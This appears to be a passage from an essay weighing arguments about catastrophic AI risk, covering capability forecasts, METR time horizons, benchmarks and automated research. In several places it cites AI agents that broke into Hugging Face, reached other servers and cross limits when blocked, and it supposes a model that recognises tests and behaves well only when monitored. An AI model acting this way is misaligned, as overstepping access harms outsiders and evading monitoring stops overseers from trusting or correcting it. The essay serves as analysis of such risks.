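Some aspects of AI progress are predictable. Amodei says that as developers add computing power and training tasks, models get predictably better at almost every mental skill anyone can measure, and that this progress has been smooth even as public opinion has swung between excitement and disappointment. Overall ability can improve steadily even when individual abilities don't. Yampolskiy cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that some physical processes that are impossible to predict in detail are predictable on a larger scale. Trends in overall ability help predict when systems will be capable enough to be dangerous, but they don't show whether those systems will exceed their limits or exactly when a particular ability will arrive.

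A stronger claim, based on the four invented scenarios set in 2028, is that autonomy is neither emergent nor unexpected, because known kinds of failure and careless users are enough to produce it. The Hugging Face breach partly supports this, since its main elements were familiar beforehand, but knowing them was not enough for OpenAI to foresee the breach. The argument helps most in predicting whether autonomous systems will appear, and much less in predicting whether they will also be capable of causing a catastrophe and will resist the people trying to stop them.

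### What unpredictability supports

Confident predictions of catastrophe depend on several uncertain steps all happening. If someone gives each of four steps a 95 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of catastrophe by that route is 81 per cent. If people are so bad at predicting AI that 70 per cent is a fairer figure for each step, the chance falls to 24 per cent. Other routes might raise the total, but they would need supporting arguments too.

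Confident reassurance has the same weakness. One unforeseen flaw could defeat all of the several safeguards that make a developer feel safe, as it could in LawZero's safety case. For example, a model that recognises tests might pass those run before release and also behave well whenever it detected monitoring.

Unpredictability should therefore make people less sure of estimates near zero or near certainty. It doesn't determine the right estimate, and it isn't evidence that catastrophe is likely. In the testing example, the developer started with a 10 per cent estimate of danger, and a pass she couldn't trust lowered it only to about 9. Arguing for a much higher figure requires evidence that training tends to produce systems that take power or resist correction.

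Yampolskiy concludes that because AI is unpredictable, it can never be made perfectly safe. But people accept bridges and medicines that aren't perfectly safe, partly because they can close a bridge or withdraw a drug. Developers who can't predict how a system will behave likewise have good reason to give it access in stages and to check before each new stage that they can still stop it. This precaution is worth taking whether the risk is 1 per cent or 30, though how much delay it justifies depends on which figure is closer to the truth.

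## Whether AI could surpass humans in capability and agency

A system that seeks power without much skill poses little danger, so the danger depends partly on whether AI could surpass people, either in capability, by doing tasks better, or in agency, by choosing its own aims and keeping to them better. There is much more evidence about capability than about agency.

### The argument in principle

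The human brain can prove theorems and run a government, so physical systems can have these abilities. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on roughly 20 watts. Evolution also built it under limits that engineers don't face. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and nerve signals travel at around 100 metres a second at best, more than a million times slower than signals in a wire. The human brain is therefore unlikely to be the most capable mind that physics allows.

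In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a lecture from about 1951, Alan Turing expected that machines able to learn for themselves would soon surpass people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought people should expect the machines to take control at some stage.

The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could therefore design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

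Whether an intelligence explosion happens depends on how fast the remaining problems get harder, which Good's argument doesn't show. Suppose the first doubling of a system's research ability takes 12 months. If each later doubling takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into five years (12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months), until the system reaches a physical limit. If each takes 20 per cent longer than the one before because the easy discoveries have gone, the tenth doubling alone will take more than five years.

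Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), uses a story about nuclear physics to answer people who say that superhuman AI will never happen. In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and thought of the nuclear chain reaction within about a day. Russell adds that it is odd for a field to reassure the public by predicting that it will fail at its central aim.

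The Rutherford story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but experts have also wrongly predicted that breakthroughs were near, including many times in AI. The brain is better evidence, though it proves only that the abilities are physically possible, as travel to another star is. An objector can accept this evidence and still argue that computers are the wrong kind of machine, or that today's methods won't produce these abilities.

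### Three objections

The most sweeping objection comes from Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that a computer can only run a mathematical model, and that nobody will ever have an adequate model of human intelligence. The mind and body, they say, form a complex system whose parts and interactions keep changing and never settle into a pattern that an equation could capture. They therefore deny that machines could surpass humans in general capability, though they accept that machines win at closed tasks such as chess. Thorstad cites their book as a challenge to Carlsmith's first premise, that it will become possible and affordable to build the relevant systems.

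Landgrebe and Smith's argument works only if a machine must model the human mind to outdo it. Engineers built aircraft that outfly birds without a mathematical model of a bird, and AlphaGo beat a Go master without anyone first writing down a model of how Go masters think. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, a claim that was more plausible in 2022 than it is now. They can reply that fluent text isn't mastery, and that a trained system will fail when the world stops resembling its training data. That is a serious point about reliability, but people also do badly in unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't show that machines can't surpass them.

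The biologist Johannes Jaeger objects to calling algorithms "agents". His paper *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* makes agency depend on self-maintenance, as does the account of minimal agency by Barandiaran and colleagues. It argues that living things have their own goals because they must keep rebuilding themselves, while someone else sets an algorithm's target. Living things also face a "large world", in which they must first work out what is relevant, whereas an algorithm works in a "small world" of problems that someone has already defined.

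Jaeger therefore denies that AI has agency in a demanding sense, and he doubts that algorithms alone will reach general intelligence. But a system can fail his test for agency and still do great damage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had no bodies to maintain, and OpenAI had given them their task. People mostly set AI systems' end goals now, but Chai and Railton see nothing in the idea of agency that requires this, since animals revise their end goals as well as their plans. They expect a system with fixed goals to adapt less well, which gives developers some reason to let systems revise their end goals.

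Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who led AI research at Meta for years, rejects only one route to human-level intelligence. In *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, published by Alliancy in September 2026, he calls language models "not a viable path" to it. One of his arguments has been that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, an answer of *n* tokens stays on course with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is 1 in 1,000, this probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 tokens and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000.

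The formula assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. Coding agents often recover by running tests, finding the error and fixing it, which is how agents now complete jobs far longer than 10,000 tokens. LeCun may still be right that language models lack something important, but he thinks other machines can have it. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed a system that predicts the consequences of possible actions and picks the ones that best meet its objectives. Such a system is closer to Carlsmith's agentic planner than a chatbot is. LeCun expects fixed, built-in objectives to keep it safe, but pessimists doubt that anyone can specify them well enough.

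### How difficult a task AI can do

The best-known measure of progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent should complete at a given rate of success. METR pays skilled people to do more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

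P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵏ),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and *k* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *k* is 1, the agent succeeds at 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour ones.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the agent usually finishes faster. The agent can't necessarily do everything a person can do in that time, because METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them. METR's human testers also know only about as much of the background as a new employee would. On tasks of roughly an hour and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest.

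METR (2026) calculated in January, using a new set of tasks, that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Its previous set gave a doubling time of 109 days. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon was also 55 per cent higher on the new tasks, although the model was the same. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

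Two later analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. It found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 systems and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases, so a straight line on METR's chart does not represent equal steps in difficulty.

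Scores on other tests have risen even faster. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games that come without instructions, so the player must discover the rules and the aim by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, up from about 0.5 per cent for the best model when the test was released in March. The software around the model made a large difference, since Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

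FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems compiled by the research group Epoch AI. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the test appeared in July 2025, and Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version 14 months later.

These results are strong evidence that AI can surpass most people at hard intellectual work, but they do not show that it can do so everywhere. *「超知能」近づく？*, a translation of Gebru and Bender's essay for MIT Technology Review, argues that the mathematical breakthroughs AI companies advertised in the summer of 2026 were less novel than they looked. FrontierMath also tests only problems that people wrote and knew to have answers a computer could check.

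### Performance on real work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmarks like METR's are badly misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He calculates that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous or impossible requests. Extrapolations from benchmarks had suggested the same success rate on tasks more than 30 times as long.

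OpenAI's November 2026 report *Research acceleration* helps explain the gap. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours without help, up from 23 per cent in March, and 35 per cent of tasks of four to eight hours, up from 13 per cent. Doubling the length of a task therefore lowered the October success rate by only 11 percentage points. A METR-style curve drawn through the two October figures puts the 50 per cent horizon at a little over two hours and the 80 per cent horizon at about 16 minutes, so how capable the same agents appear depends heavily on the success rate chosen.

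The kind of work mattered more than its length. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that they often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a person a long time to correct. Naam is right that performance on real work lags far behind the benchmarks, but OpenAI's success rates roughly doubled in seven months, so progress has not stopped.

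### Who chooses the problem

In nearly all these tests, someone other than the AI chose the goal. Even in ARC-AGI-3, where the player has to discover the goal, a designer set it. Research is a better test of agency in the fuller sense, because a good researcher has to choose a question, notice when it is the wrong one, and keep working on the right one for months without anyone checking.

In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Both companies were measuring themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude also does this work under human supervision, so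 "leads" suggests more independence than Claude has.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases make a very small sample, and authors may judge rivals to their own work harshly. Still, the agents failed at the part of research that a benchmark would have left out.

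Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article's explanation is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, and nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was a good choice.

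OpenAI's researchers describe a similar division of labour. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that they credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Specialists in the first stage of training had developed some solutions with an agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

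A model can also be highly capable and still have poor judgement. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what its user wanted. This is a blogger's impression of a new product, but it fits the other evidence.

AI can speed up research without choosing its direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the assessment's main figure, that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, used mainly as an assistant, but saw signs that fully autonomous contributions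 would soon play a larger role.

Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's own warning that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement. Staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that a staff survey did little to support Anthropic's conclusions about the risk from automated research. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

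If AI systems can't choose good research questions, Good's intelligence explosion will be slower, because people remain the bottleneck. This limitation gives much less protection against dangerous agency. The museum's agent was pursuing an assigned goal, and the skills that help with assigned tasks are improving fastest.

### Forecasts and the "normal technology" view

Forecasts of when AI will surpass people differ by decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) used a demanding definition, a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. Someone who held both median views would put the chance of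 it happening by 2050 at about 40 per cent.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. But when they were asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation*, the 50 per cent date was 2116. The two questions are so similar that most of the 69-year difference must come from their wording, so neither date deserves much weight.

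The AI Futures Project is among the forecasters with early timelines. Its AI 2027 scenario had superhuman AI programmers arriving in 2027. Commentators disagree about how accurate the scenario has been so far. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes METR's findings at Anthropic to mean that progress is several months ahead of the scenario, while Naam finds that the scenario overstates the length of real tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100. They can both be right, because Zvi is looking at how fast research is accelerating and Naam at how reliably agents do ordinary work.

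Forecasters have recently underestimated AI's performance on benchmarks. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR forecaster found within weeks that her January 2026 predictions for software engineering were much too conservative. Zvi recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the framing of these forecasts. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which changed the economy profoundly but took decades because factories had to reorganise around it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products, and they expect the later stages to be slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power,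 arguing that a system can be better than people at many tasks and still control nothing if people decide what it can access. When METR reported models' poor results on open-ended tasks, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised.

This is the most useful of the sceptical views, because it doesn't depend on AI failing any particular test. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept superhuman scores in mathematics and still expect people to keep control. Slow adoption limits the harm that a hospital's or a bank's AI can do, but it limits the harm from a developer's own systems much less. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack reached another company's servers during a test, before any customer had adopted it. So the view is more convincing about jobs and economic growth than about a laboratory losing control of a system it has just trained.

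### From "cannot be ruled out" to "deserves serious work"

None of the objections rules out AI that is more capable than people and hard to correct. But we can rule out almost nothing, so an argument for acting on this possibility needs an estimate of how likely it is.

The required probability can be low without being tiny. British safety regulators treat a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industrial activity may normally impose on members of the public. That adds up to about 0.5 per cent over 50 years, so a 0.5 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone in that time would put each person at the limit. Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent by 2070 works out at about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. The catastrophe he describes need not kill everyone, but the comparison also leaves out future generations.

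The work must also have some chance of succeeding. If *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *r* the fraction of that probability the work would remove, and *N* the number of people at risk, the work saves *p* × *r* × *N* lives on average. If *p* and *r* are both 1 per cent and *N* is eight billion, that is 800,000 lives.

A critic will object that this formula can justify any fear, however remote. With *p* at one in a million, it still gives 80 lives, and if trillions of future people are counted, the result can be large even when the probability is close to zero. Philosophers call an extreme version of this Pascal's mugging. A stranger demands your wallet and promises to save a huge number of lives in return. However little you believe him, he can always raise the number.

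The reply is that a fear should first be investigated, and that it deserves further attention only if it survives the investigation. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened in 2008, some people feared that it would create a black hole that would swallow the earth. Physicists took this seriously enough to write a safety review, in which they pointed out that cosmic rays have been striking the earth and other bodies with at least as much energy for billions of years, and the earth is still here. The review took few resources and gave people a good reason to stop worrying.

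Concern about advanced AI differs from Pascal's mugging because evidence can count for or against it. Cosmic rays gave reassurance about particle colliders because nature had already produced similar collisions without disaster, but nobody has found an equivalent natural test of systems more capable than people. Investigators have found AI agents that cross limits when blocked, and also good reasons to doubt that this amounts to a drive for power. The mugger's story cannot be tested, and an opposite story, in which handing over the wallet causes the disaster, is just as likely. This distinction holds only if people lower their estimates of the risk when the evidence is reassuring. Anyone who counts good behaviour as deception, whatever the model's abilities, makes the claim of danger as untestable as the mugger's.

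Thorstad thinks the attention that governments now give to existential risk from AI calls for a correspondingly strong argument, and he doubts that the argument from power-seeking is strong enough. That standard is fair, but how strong the argument must be depends on the measure it is meant to justify. A modest probability of catastrophe is enough to justify paying researchers to find out whether agents obey an order to stop. Halting development for years would delay medicines and much else, so justifying it would take either a much higher probability or good evidence that less drastic measures would not work.

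Other critics say that even work that takes few resources does harm by distracting people from the damage AI already causes, such as biased decisions and lost privacy. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs this argument and finds its causal claims poorly supported. For example, critics blame talk of extinction for the surge of investment in AI, but ChatGPT led to both. Legislators' time is limited, so the two concerns do compete to some extent. They compete least over work on agents that exceed their instructions, because a test that catches an agent cancelling a stranger's gym booking is useful even if nothing worse ever happens.
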